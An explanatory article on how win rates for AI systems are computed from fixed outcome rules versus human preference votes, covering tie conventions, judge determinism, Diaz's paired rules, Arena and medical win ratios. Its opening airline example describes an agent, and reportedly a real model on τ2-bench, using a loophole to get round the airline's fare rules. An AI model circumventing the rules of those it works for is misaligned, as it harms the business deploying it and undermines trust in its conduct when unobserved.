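# Win rates from deterministic paired outcomes and from human preference judgements: what each measures

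## What the two win rates are

A win rate is the percentage of head-to-head comparisons that one AI system wins against another. Researchers use win rates to rank chatbots, software agents and robot controllers. They decide the winner of each comparison mainly by applying a fixed rule to the recorded results of both systems, or by showing both results to people and asking which is better. Either percentage may be called a "preference win rate", although the two methods can favour different systems.

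Suppose two agents are tested as an airline's booking assistant. A customer with a cheap ticket asks to move to a later flight. The fare rules forbid changes to such tickets, and the test author expects the booking to stay as it was. Agent A explains the rule and leaves the booking unchanged. Agent B finds a loophole, a series of permitted steps that gets the customer onto the later flight. A script then compares the booking database with the state the test author expected. A passes and B fails, so A wins. A person who reads both conversations picks B, because the customer got the flight. This example is invented, but a model has done something similar to B. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions that Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a test suite that simulates customer service. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view,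 found a better solution for the user.

Each agent in the example is a policy, a mapping from situations or prompts to actions or responses. (This is unrelated to the airline's own policies.) Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define a robot's policy as a mapping from its observations and task to a probability distribution over its next actions. A language model fits the same definition, with text in place of movements.

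The outcome is the recorded result of a run. Anthropic defines it as the final state of the environment. For example, an agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Many rules also use step counts or partial progress, so the recorded outcome includes those too.

A paired comparison gives two policies the same task from the same starting point and records one verdict on the two results. The starting points can match exactly in simulation but only closely with physical robots. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares robot policies in simulation under identical initial conditions and instructions. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses physical robots and lets evaluators choose any scene and task, but requires them to restore the scene before the second policy runs.

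The outcome win rate is the share of paired tasks on which a fixed, written comparison rule, applied to the recorded results, ranks one policy above the other. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), success beats failure, the run with fewer steps wins if both succeed, and anything else is a tie. The human preference win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which people choose one policy's output over the other's, under a stated protocol. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) defines the underlying quantity as the probability that a randomly sampled evaluator prefers one model "under the given evaluation protocol", so a new pool of evaluators or new instructions may change the quantity itself.

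### One formula for both

The usual formula gives each side half of every tie:

$$W(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\text{wins of } A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Suppose A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, B wins 30, and 30 are ties. Then W(A over B) is 55% and W(B over A) is 45%. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, gets the same figure by giving each task a preference between −1 and +1, with 0 for indifference, then adding one and halving to get a fraction of a win. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* reports the unconverted average preference, so an even match is 0 rather than 50%, and the example above would be 0.10.

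An evaluator can count ties as half a win for each side, drop them, or report them as a separate share. Lee drops them to study people's decisive choices.

| Treatment of ties | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win to each side | 55% | 45% |
| Dropped | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Reported separately | 40% wins, 30% ties | 30% wins, 30% ties |

Published figures sometimes use the last convention but print only part of it. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their task scores, counts a tie as a win for neither side and keeps it in the denominator, so A would have 40% and B 30%. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compares models with human professionals on office tasks, adds the model's ties to its wins in its headline figure of 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. By that count A would have 70% and B 60%. All of these figures are correct, but they can't be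 compared with one another. The choice of convention matters little when ties are rare, but Diaz found ties on about 75% of comparisons where a rule records only success or failure. With that many ties, a percentage is nearly impossible to interpret unless its tie convention is stated.

Both win rates are the average of *v*, the verdict on one comparison, which is 1 if A wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if B wins. A fixed function of the two records supplies *v* for an outcome win rate, while a person who has seen the two results supplies it for a human preference win rate. The tasks and runs can be the same for both, so the source of the verdict may be the only difference.

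The source of a verdict also limits the evidence behind it. A script that checks a database row has no access to the tone of the conversation, while a person who reads the conversation may not know what is in the database. Atreya and colleagues list a session in which two policies each had to take an object out of a bowl, and both earned full marks. The evaluator still preferred the policy that had set the object down on the table beside the bowl, as "the more natural thing to do". A rule that used only the scores would have recorded a tie. The evaluator entered both the scores and the preference, so this was a human tie-break rather than a disagreement between a person and a fixed rule.

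### What "deterministic" refers to

"Deterministic" in "deterministic paired outcomes" could describe the policy, the environment or the scoring rule. Writers also use the word for a language model judge with its randomness switched off. These properties are independent, and each supports a different claim.

A deterministic policy always gives the same response in the same situation. Most deployed language models instead compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a decoder usually draws from those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator. Anyone who fixes the state of that generator, together with the model's weights, its input, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment, can reproduce the run even though the policy samples. With another seed, the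 same agent might call a different tool and reach a different outcome.

An environment is deterministic if the same action from the same starting state always produces the same result. Live databases, web pages, clocks and human users are not deterministic in practice, because their state changes between runs. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed can't keep a web page from changing. Testers who want a repeatable environment need snapshots or recorded tool outputs.

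A scoring rule is deterministic if the same two records always give the same verdict. Comparing step counts and checking for a database row are both deterministic, so anyone with the logs and the rule can reproduce the verdict. The policy and the environment don't have to be deterministic, but they affect whether a fresh run would produce the same logs. Suppose two copies of an agent attempt the same tasks independently, and each succeeds on each task with probability 75%, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration. On 37.5% of tasks, one copy will succeed and the other will fail. The verdict on each of those tasks is reproducible from the logs, even though it ranks one copy above an identical one.

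The hardest case is a model judge at temperature zero. Temperature sets how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and at zero the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, so the judge should give the same verdict every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why it may not. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the sum. In fast inference software, that order depends on the shape of the computation, which depends on how many other requests share the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and the text then continues differently. This suggests that a judge's verdict is most likely to change between runs when the comparison is close.

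Engineers can remove the effect by using routines whose results do not depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab wrote such routines and obtained identical outputs across 1,000 runs of one model, but throughput fell by roughly 61.5%. Setting the temperature to zero does not by itself guarantee identical outputs. Stored verdicts, whether from people or a model, add up to the same percentage every time they are counted. If the same pairs are judged again, a fixed rule will return the same verdicts, a model judge will do so only under controlled numerics, and people may change their minds.

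A reproducible verdict can still be wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a task in OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark in which scripts check the results. The agent has to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. One agent saved it as "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepts several names, including "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", but not that one, so it records a failure. It would do so on every repetition, and in a paired comparison the agent would lose each time to one that used "Hua.jpg".

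Measurement theory calls the two properties reliability, which is stability under repetition or resampling, and validity, which is whether a measure captures what its users intend. Diaz reports that plain success rate did poorly on a test of validity but very well on one test of reliability. For the validity test, he added increasing amounts of noise to an optimal policy in small simulated worlds, which gave him a set of agents whose true order he knew. Success rate recovered that order in only 12.8% of pairs, because many of the agents succeeded and differed only in how they got there. On his main benchmarks, however, removing any single task never reversed which of two systems came out ahead. Part of that stability is an artefact of coarseness, because when each task counts as a whole win or loss, removing one can at worst turn a narrow lead into a tie.

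### Verdicts from a model

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many evaluators ask a language model to compare the two outputs, or they score each output with a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an output is. A model-judged win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which such a model picks one policy's output. In a typical procedure, described in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), the judge receives each pair twice, with the order swapped, because its verdict may depend on which output comes first. The evaluators discard any pair with conflicting verdicts, so the denominator includes ties but not those pairs.

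A win rate from a model judge is not an outcome measure, even though the procedure runs without people. A practical test is whether someone could work out the winner by hand from the two records and the written rule. They could for "fewer steps wins", but not for a model judge, because the verdict depends on the judge's weights and prompt, and the only way to learn it is to run the model. Anthropic lists code-based, model-based and human graders as separate types, and describes model-based graders as non-deterministic and in need of calibration against people. If a rule combines a database check with a model's rating of the agent's tone, the win rate is partly model-judged.

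Reward models blur the line further because their scores are predictions, but comparing two scores looks like applying a fixed rule. Tian and colleagues filmed a robot instructed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models in their study assigned rising rewards throughout the video. A record of contacts between the lid and the bowl would have been an outcome.

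The same tasks can be judged by human experts or by a model. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals in the relevant occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists GDPval-AA, a benchmark of 220 GDPval tasks in which a judge panel makes the pairwise comparisons. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that an earlier version used a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, so a win in that version was Gemini's choice rather than a human expert's.

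### What the numbers stand in for

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is cheaper or easier to obtain. Patwardhan and colleagues use the word this way for the automated grader they released with GDPval. They offer it because expert grading is expensive, but they do not consider it a full substitute. The experts' choices are also a proxy when the question is whether the work would hold up in use. A database check is a proxy for whether the customer got what she needed.

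Alignment quality is how far a system does what its users and others affected by it have good reason to want, even when nobody checks. Neither win rate measures this directly. In the airline example, the script encodes what the test author expected, and the person's vote reflects how things went for the customer. The airline's interests matter too, because agent B got around its fare rules, and an evaluator who considered that might well have voted for A. Both verdicts also give little indication of what B would do if it found a similar gap in the rules on refunds or identity checks, in a conversation that no one will read.

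Both rates also depend on the opponent. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a win rate against a stated opponent is the only kind of evaluation that preference data alone can support. That may be so, but a system can win 90% of its comparisons against a poor opponent and still be poor. What can we infer about a system's alignment quality from a 55% outcome win rate, and what from a 55% human preference win rate?

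## How a win rate is computed from paired outcomes

An evaluator computes an outcome win rate in five steps: fixing the tasks and their starting conditions, running both policies, recording the results, applying the comparison rule to each pair of records, and averaging the verdicts. Decisions at each step affect the percentage. Changing the comparison rule can even reverse the winner when the records stay the same.

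Diaz followed this procedure in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. He generated layouts from numbered random seeds until he ran out of new ones, which gave him 48 distinct layouts. He stored each layout's seed and the positions of the agent, key, door and goal. His software rechecked those positions whenever a policy started, so every policy faced the same 48 problems. Each policy had one attempt per layout, with at most 150 steps.

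At each step, the log of an attempt recorded the agent's position, the object it was carrying and whether the door was open. A script then found the steps at which the agent picked up the key, opened the door and reached the goal, and gave a third of the credit for each. The finished record might show a third of the credit at step 5, two thirds at step 9 and full credit at step 14.

A comparison rule needs only two such records, so an evaluator can apply a new rule to old records, or compare a third policy with the first two without rerunning those two. The evaluator can just as easily try several rules and publish the most flattering result, so a win rate is more convincing if the evaluator chose the rule before seeing the records.

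The last step is usually a plain average, which gives every task the same weight, even when some tasks are near-duplicates. WebArena, a collection of web-browsing tasks, has 812 tasks made from 241 underlying requests, according to *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*. A request with six variants therefore has three times the influence on the win rate of a request with two.

### Six comparison rules

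Diaz compares six rules that all use the return, which is the share of full credit a run has earned so far. The return starts at 0, never falls, and equals 1 when the agent completes the task. He writes *g*(*R*) for the first step at which a run's return is at least *R*, and sets it to infinity if the return never reaches *R*.

Three of the rules give each run a score of its own. The preference for A over B is then A's score minus B's.

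| Rule | Score of one run |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if *g*(1) is finite, otherwise 0 |
| Partial return | The highest return the run reached |
| Success weighted by path length | 1 / *g*(1), or 0 if the run failed |

Success weighted by path length normally compares the length of a run with the shortest possible route. Diaz's version divides success by the number of steps, which doesn't require knowing the shortest route. A success in 10 steps scores 0.1, and one in 11 steps scores about 0.091.

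The other three rules compare the two records directly. Lexicographic return starts at full success and works downwards:

$$\Delta_{\text{LR}}(A,B) = \operatorname{sgn}\big[g_B(R^*) - g_A(R^*)\big]$$

Here sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero, and *R*\* is the highest return that the two runs reached at different steps. If one run succeeds and the other fails, the successful run wins. If both succeed, the faster one wins. If both fail, or both finish at the same step, the run that reached *R*\* first wins. The result is always a win, a loss or a tie.

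Return-paired preference makes a comparison at every level of return and weights each one by the amount of credit at stake:

$$\Delta_{\text{RPP}}(A,B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,\operatorname{sgn}\big[g_B(R_k) - g_A(R_k)\big]$$

The levels *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are 0, 1 and every return that either run reached. A level that neither run reached contributes nothing.

Interval-paired preference has the same weights, but compares how long each run took to get from one level to the next:

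$$\Delta_{\text{IPP}}(A,B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,\operatorname{sgn}\big[\delta_B^k - \delta_A^k\big], \qquad \delta^k = g(R_k) - g(R_{k-1})$$

Many benchmarks log only whether the agent succeeded and how many steps it took. On such logs, these last three rules give the same result. A success beats a failure, and if two runs tie on success, the one with fewer steps wins.

### Five tasks and four win rates

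Diaz illustrates the effect of speed with an invented example of two agents and five tasks.

| Task | Steps taken by A | Steps taken by B | Winner by success alone | Winner if speed breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Tie | B |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | Tie | B |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | Tie | B |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | Tie | B |
| 5 | 1 | Failed | A | A |

B took fewer steps than A on every task that both agents solved, but a benchmark that reported averages would show A ahead on both success rate and steps. A solves 100% of the tasks and B solves 80%. A averages 7.2 steps on the tasks it solves, and B averages 7.75. A's average is lower because it includes task 5, which A solved in one step and B did not solve. On the four tasks they both solved, A averages 8.75 steps and B averages 7.75.

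Judged by success alone, A wins one task and ties four. Its win rate is 100% if the evaluator drops ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a win. If speed breaks the ties, A loses all four and its win rate falls to 20%.

Diaz calls the conclusion that A dominates erroneous, because B wins 80% of the tasks. But A's 20% win rate doesn't establish which agent is better, because it gives B's failure on task 5 the same weight as A's one extra step on any other task. A is the better choice for someone who needs every task completed.

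Success weighted by path length does account for the size of each difference, and it reverses the result again. A's average score is 0.355 and B's is 0.260, which converts to a win rate of 54.7% for A. B loses a full point by failing task 5 and gains only about 0.009 on each of tasks 2 to 4, where it finishes one step sooner. But this rule also weights steps oddly, since finishing in one step instead of two adds 0.5, about 55 times as much as finishing in 10 steps instead of 11.

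Diaz objects to scores like this one mainly because they assume an exact relationship between time and value, which may not hold across domains. His three paired rules assume only that sooner is better, so a lead of one step counts as much as a lead of a hundred.

### One pair with two winners

The rules can also disagree about a single pair of runs. Suppose run X reaches a return of 0.6 at step 2 and finishes at step 10, while run Y reaches 0.6 at step 4 and finishes at step 8.

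Under lexicographic return, Y wins because it finished first. Under return-paired preference, X was first up to the level of 0.6, which adds 0.6 to X's score, and Y was first through the remaining 0.4, which subtracts 0.4. The total is +0.2, so X wins. The results under each of the six rules are as follows.

| Rule | Preference for X | X's share of a win |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 50% |
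| Partial return | 0 | 50% |
| Success weighted by path length | −0.025 | 48.75% |
| Lexicographic return | −1 | 0% |
| Return-paired preference | +0.2 | 60% |
| Interval-paired preference | +0.2 | 60% |

Return-paired and interval-paired preference agree here, but a small change makes them differ. If Y finishes at step 11 instead of step 8, X reaches both levels first and its return-paired preference rises to +1. Its interval-paired preference stays at +0.2 because Y still covers the last stretch faster, taking seven steps while X takes eight.

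The result is more worrying if X stalls at 0.6 and never finishes, while Y still finishes at step 8. The return-paired preference for X remains +0.2, because X was first to 0.6 of the credit and Y's success earns only the remaining 0.4. A failed run therefore beats a successful one, which can't happen under lexicographic return.

Diaz recommends return-paired preference where cumulative reward matters and no level of return is special, as in a game where the agent collects points. He recommends lexicographic return for evaluators who want a measure close to the success rate. Lexicographic return would suit the flight example better, because a booking that is 60% complete is of little use to an airline customer.

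### How the rules performed

Diaz tested the six rules on five families of benchmarks, with 12 to 54 models on each set of tasks. Four families had existing logs: AgentBoard (household, shopping and other interactive tasks), the OpenHands Index (mostly software engineering), TheAgentCompany (175 office tasks) and TALES (text adventures). For the fifth, a set of grid worlds including DoorKey, he ran his own agents. Because the rules work on stored logs, an ordinary laptop was enough for the whole analysis.

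| Rule | Tied comparisons | Pairs in the known order | Model pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.9% | 12.8% | 58.5% |
| Partial return | 49.7% | 12.8% | 73.4% |
| Success weighted by path length | 63.4% | 91.8% | 60.2% |
| Lexicographic return | 33.9% | 95.6% | 77.8% |
| Return-paired preference | 34.8% | 94.2% | 78.4% |
| Interval-paired preference | 35.1% | 95.8% | 73.8% |

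The largest practical gain is in the first column, where the three paired rules cut the share of ties to about 35%. Any comparison that success decides has the same winner under lexicographic return, but success decides only about 25% of comparisons and lexicographic return decides about 66%. Speed or partial progress accounts for the 41-point difference, which is 62% of the comparisons lexicographic return decides. On these benchmarks, most wins under lexicographic return therefore mean that an agent was faster or got further, rather than that it succeeded where the other failed.

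The drop in ties comes from the timing information rather than from pairing. Diaz also tried discounted return, an ordinary score that gives later rewards progressively less weight, and it left ties on 33.9% of comparisons too. It distinguished about as many model pairs as the paired rules did. In the grid worlds, where he knew the correct order, the paired rules identified over 60% of the true differences with statistical confidence, compared with 47% for discounted return.

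Breaking ties at random would also reduce their number, so Diaz tested whether the extra verdicts were noise. He compared runs of a model with other runs of the same model and found no significant difference under any of the six rules. He also split the tasks into random halves and ranked the systems on each half. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 for both lexicographic return and return-paired preference, and 0.73 for success rate.

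The success rate separated models best on tasks of medium difficulty. When nearly all models succeed, or nearly all fail, their success rates are almost the same. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems. Diaz's results suggest that the scoring rule is sometimes responsible, though researchers often attribute saturation to tasks that have become too easy. Two agents that both solve every task have the same success rate but may differ a great deal in how long they take.

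Diaz constructed the "known order" himself in the test with noisy copies of an optimal policy, which he ran with twenty agents in each of three grid worlds, or 190 pairs per world. In two of the worlds, the success rate ordered none of the pairs correctly. A random move often just adds a few steps to an agent's run, so rules that reward speed are well suited to this test. The scores of about 95% are good evidence that the paired rules can detect random errors in an agent's actions. But no person watched these runs or said which was better, so the scores are not evidence that people would choose the same winners.

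Diaz also deleted rewards from the logs at random to test the rules on incomplete records. The paired rules became less accurate but remained more accurate than the success rate, which at first improved. Its accuracy rose from 12.8% towards the 50% expected from guessing because the deletions broke its ties at random. A rule that mostly returns ties can score below chance even if it ranks few pairs in the wrong order.

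Diaz states several limitations. The rules that use partial credit depend on it reflecting real progress, so they are less valid where the sub-goals don't match what the user wants. Speed may not be desirable in every domain. The rules also weigh completion, partial progress and time differently, so choosing one is a judgement about what matters. Because the strongest evidence comes from synthetic worlds, he calls for further validation on real agents.

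### Whose preference it is

The paired rules grew out of research on search engines, where the "preference" belongs to a modelled user. Diaz and Ferraro (2022), in *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics*, proposed a rule called recall-paired preference for comparing two ranked lists of results. They imagine users who each want a certain number of relevant results and want to find them with as little effort as possible. A user who wants three relevant results will prefer the list in which the third one appears higher up. The rule averages over these imagined users:

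$$\text{RPP}(A,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(i)\,\operatorname{sgn}\big[s_B(i) - s_A(i)\big]$$

Here *s*(*i*) is the position of the *i*-th relevant result in a list, *m* is the number of relevant results, and *p*(*i*) is the assumed share of users who want exactly *i* of them.

Suppose list A has its relevant results in positions 1, 6 and 7, and list B has them in positions 2, 3 and 4. A user who wants only one result prefers A, and users who want two or three prefer B. If each group makes up a third of the users, the preference for A over B is −1/3 and B wins. Diaz and Ferraro also tried weights proportional to 1/*i*, where *i* is the number of results a user wants, so that users who want fewer results make up a larger share. With those weights the preference is +1/11 and A wins. The winner therefore depends on the assumed mix of users, even with the same lists and relevance labels.

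A win rate computed from paired outcomes still depends on people, because somebody has to say which results are relevant. For their recommendation data, Diaz and Ferraro counted a film, book or beer as relevant if a user had rated it 4 or higher, but nobody looked at two lists and chose between them.

Lexicographic return has a similar origin. In *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023) built a rule around the user who wants every relevant result and so has to read furthest. In the example above, B wins under that rule because its last relevant result is in fourth place and A's is in seventh. They write that user studies can't validate such a rule, since it deliberately emphasises needs that are rare among actual users, and they defend it with arguments from philosophy and economics instead. That is a reasonable way to justify a standard, but the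 rule could fully meet that standard and still disagree with most users.

In Diaz's 2026 rules, steps replace list positions, and the modelled user wants the same progress sooner. He describes the resulting rates as comparable with "arena-style" win rates from people's votes, but he collected no votes on these runs. A real user could easily disagree with the modelled one. Suppose two agents book the right flight, but one first asks the customer to confirm the price. Many customers would prefer the agent that asked, but the question adds a step, so that agent loses under all three paired rules if the log contains only success and steps.

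### The rule in use

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* uses return-paired preference to test whether agents work better when they can look up what other agents did on earlier tasks. The experiments use 34 language models, and the logs record only success and the number of steps. The results below are for ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark of household tasks with 274 test tasks. A reranker is a second program that reorders the retrieved examples by how helpful they are likely to be.

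| Set-up | Success rate | Average steps | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-up | 47.1% | 11.8 | −0.159 |
| Look-up by similarity | 55.1% | 11.2 | −0.045 |
| Neural-network reranker | 58.6% | 11.0 | −0.005 |
| LambdaMART reranker | 57.2% | 10.8 | +0.061 |
| SVMRank reranker | 64.3% | 10.3 | +0.147 |

Each preference is an average over comparisons with the other four set-ups. The best value, +0.147, converts to a win rate of about 57%, and the worst to about 42%. Of the two middle rerankers, the neural network solves slightly more tasks, but LambdaMART has the higher preference because speed also counts.

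The five preferences add up to zero because every win for one set-up is a loss for another. Each preference depends on the other set-ups in the comparison, and according to the paper, the values are comparable only within one table. In a separate comparison of three ways to restrict the look-up, the unrestricted version solves 64.6% of the tasks, about the same as SVMRank in the table, but its average preference is only +0.057. The other two versions solve 59.9% and 63.1%, so it faces stronger opposition than SVMRank does.

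### Related measures in other fields

Win rates from recorded results are older than Diaz's rules. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark that tested language models on 16 core scenarios and ranked them by mean win rate. A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it outscores on each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The calculation compares models' scores on whole scenarios rather than their results on single tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes this method as a Borda count, a voting system that awards points by rank.

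*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) dropped the mean win rate from a newer version of the benchmark because the rate depends on which models are compared and because small changes in scores can reverse ranks.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 50% | 75% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | – | 25% |

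When only A and B are compared, each wins one scenario, so their win rates are equal, although A's winning margin is thirty times as large as B's. Adding C puts A ahead of B without changing either model's scores. C scores between them on the first scenario and below both on the second, so A beats it twice and B beats it once.

Xu and colleagues now rank models by mean score. This solves both problems, but one unusually high score can put a model first. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first among the 22 models they tested mainly because of its result in competition mathematics, while other models led most of the remaining scenarios.

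In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, a related measure called the probability of improvement estimates how likely one algorithm is to outscore another on a randomly chosen task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended it as one of several ways to compare algorithms. Because the same algorithm can produce quite different agents when training starts from different random seeds, the calculation compares every training run of one algorithm with every run of the other on the same task. It counts equal scores as half a win and averages over tasks. Like the mean win rate, it depends only on which score is higher and ignores the size of the lead.

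Medical researchers use a version called the win ratio, in which a trial's designers rank the possible outcomes by importance. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) presented it as a remedy for a common problem in heart trials, which often count only the first bad event each patient suffers. A patient who goes into hospital in March and dies in June counts as a hospital admission, and the analysis ignores the death.

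The win ratio compares patients in pairs, one from each treatment group. If one patient died first while researchers were following both, the other wins. If neither died in that time, the patient who stayed out of hospital longer wins. If neither went into hospital, the pair is a tie. This is the same structure as lexicographic return, with survival in place of success. Two AI agents can attempt exactly the same task, but a patient in these trials receives only one of the treatments. Wang and colleagues matched patients with similar risks. The more common method today compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other.

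The win ratio is wins divided by losses, while the win rate is the percentage of pairs won, counting each tie as half a win. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* compares two treatments for severe stroke in the TENSION trial. The group that had a procedure to restore blood flow as well as medical treatment won 60.4% of the pairs, lost 37.6% and tied 2.0%, giving a win ratio of 1.61 and a win rate of 61.4%.

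Ties can make the win ratio misleading, which is one of the objections Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) raise in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*. In a large trial of the heart drug empagliflozin, 75.6% of the pairs were ties, because most patients in both groups survived and stayed out of hospital. The win ratio was 1.25, so patients on the drug won about 56% of the decided pairs, but only about 51% of all pairs if ties count as half a win. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, agree that the ratio is not enough and recommend also reporting the difference between the percentages of wins and losses.

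Ajufo and colleagues also object that a win counts the same whichever outcome decided it. Living longer earns a patient one win, and so does scoring better on a questionnaire. Pocock and colleagues describe a smaller empagliflozin trial whose fourth and last criterion was the change in patients' scores on a symptom questionnaire. The first three criteria, which covered death and heart failure events, left 69.5% of the pairs tied, so the questionnaire contributed most to the positive result. In Diaz's benchmarks, speed and partial progress also decide most of the comparisons that have a winner. In both cases the first criterion takes priority whenever it separates a pair, but it may separate only a minority of pairs.

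Medical researchers often state who ranked the outcomes. *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint*, a study of data from the LANDMARK trial, reports that ten physicians ranked four outcomes through a Delphi process, a structured way to reach agreement among experts. They agreed on the order before anyone analysed the one-year results, although the trial's 30-day results were already public. The ranking reflects those physicians' priorities, and a panel of patients might have chosen a different order. Similarly, a rule that ranks AI agents by success and then by speed reflects its author's decision about what counts as better.

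## How a win rate is computed from human judgements

Human raters compare the outputs themselves, so the evaluator doesn't have to write a comparison rule in advance. The evaluator chooses prompts, has both systems respond, and finds raters. The evaluator then hides which system produced which output, randomises their order on the screen, and asks the raters a question. Finally, the evaluator records each choice or tie, discards comparisons that fail certain checks, and averages the rest. Each step affects whose preferences are counted or what those preferences are about.

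Under a given protocol, the human preference win rate is

$$W(A \text{ over } B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A(x),\; b \sim B(x)}\big[v_r(x,a,b)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *r* is a rater, *a* and *b* are the outputs of the two systems, and *v* is the rater's verdict, scored as before. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over prompts, raters, the randomness in the outputs, the order of the outputs on the screen and the rater's inconsistency. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write the same quantity more briefly as the expected vote for a given pair of models.

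Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known protocol of this kind. Visitors to its public website type a prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to produce a public ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers.

### Prompts and raters

On Arena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. The site does not suggest prompts. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

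The win rate depends on who votes. Suppose programmers prefer model A in 70% of their comparisons, and everyone else prefers it in 40%. If programmers cast 20% of the votes, A's win rate is 46%. If they cast 60%, it rises to 58%, although neither model has changed.

Arena's mix of prompts changed in 2026. In March, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it began counting those votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These chats have longer and harder prompts, and more of them involve coding. Arena also limits how many copies of the most common prompts it counts, which reduces the influence of popular greetings and removes about 10% of all submitted votes.

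Visitors may vote as often as they like, so the percentage is an average over votes rather than over people. If one person votes for A 50 times and 50 others vote once each, 20 of them for A, then A wins 70% of the votes but has the support of only 41% of the voters. The average Arena user had cast fewer than three votes by January 2024. Each person has far more weight in a small panel. Chiang and colleagues list a dataset from Anthropic in which 143 people account for 338,704 conversations, or about 2,400 each.

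An evaluator who sets the prompts can choose the raters separately. GDPval, for example, had professionals judge outputs for tasks from their own occupations. Several people can then judge the same pair of outputs, which shows how much they disagree, and experts may notice errors that most visitors would miss. But the evaluator decides which tasks matter, and the raters judge answers to questions they did not ask.

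Arena's video rankings have used votes from both prompt authors and other people. They began on Discord, a chat service, where people could vote on videos made from someone else's prompt. In August 2025, Arena published one ranking from everyone's votes and another from only the prompt authors' votes. Since March 2026, only authors have voted. Other voters have only the prompt to tell them what its author wanted, so they may give more weight to which video looks better.

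Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a protocol that falls between these two. Prolific sells researchers access to paid participants. For HUMAINE, its study of how people experience AI, it recruited 23,707 people from the general population of the UK and the US. Each person talks to two anonymous models about a topic they choose and then compares them.

| | Arena's text comparisons | HUMAINE | Experts on set tasks |
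|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the prompt or topic | The voter | The rater | The evaluator |
| Who judges | Any visitor | A recruited UK and US sample | People in the relevant occupation |
| Judgements per pair of outputs | One | One | One or more |
| What the rater gives | One overall vote | Four ratings and an overall winner | Whatever the evaluator asks for |

Win rates depend on who the raters are, even when the sample is balanced. In HUMAINE, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's leading model rank three to four places higher on average with American raters, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher with British raters. A panel from one country could produce a noticeably different ranking.

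### Outputs and opponents

Each comparison normally uses a new response from each model, so the win rate reflects the randomness in both models' responses. It also reflects settings that a model's name may not show. For example, Arena lists versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately when another company hosts them, because differences in hosting may affect the results.

Developers can also test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under codenames. If a developer releases only the version with the best score, luck probably contributed to that score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out two safeguards. A score from votes cast before release remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants a ranking at the time of an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one the public will get.

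A model's win rate against the whole field depends on how often it faces each opponent. Suppose a model wins 80% of its comparisons with a weak opponent and 40% with a strong one. If the weak opponent appears in 90% of the comparisons, the model's overall win rate is 76%. If the two appear equally often, it is 60%. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

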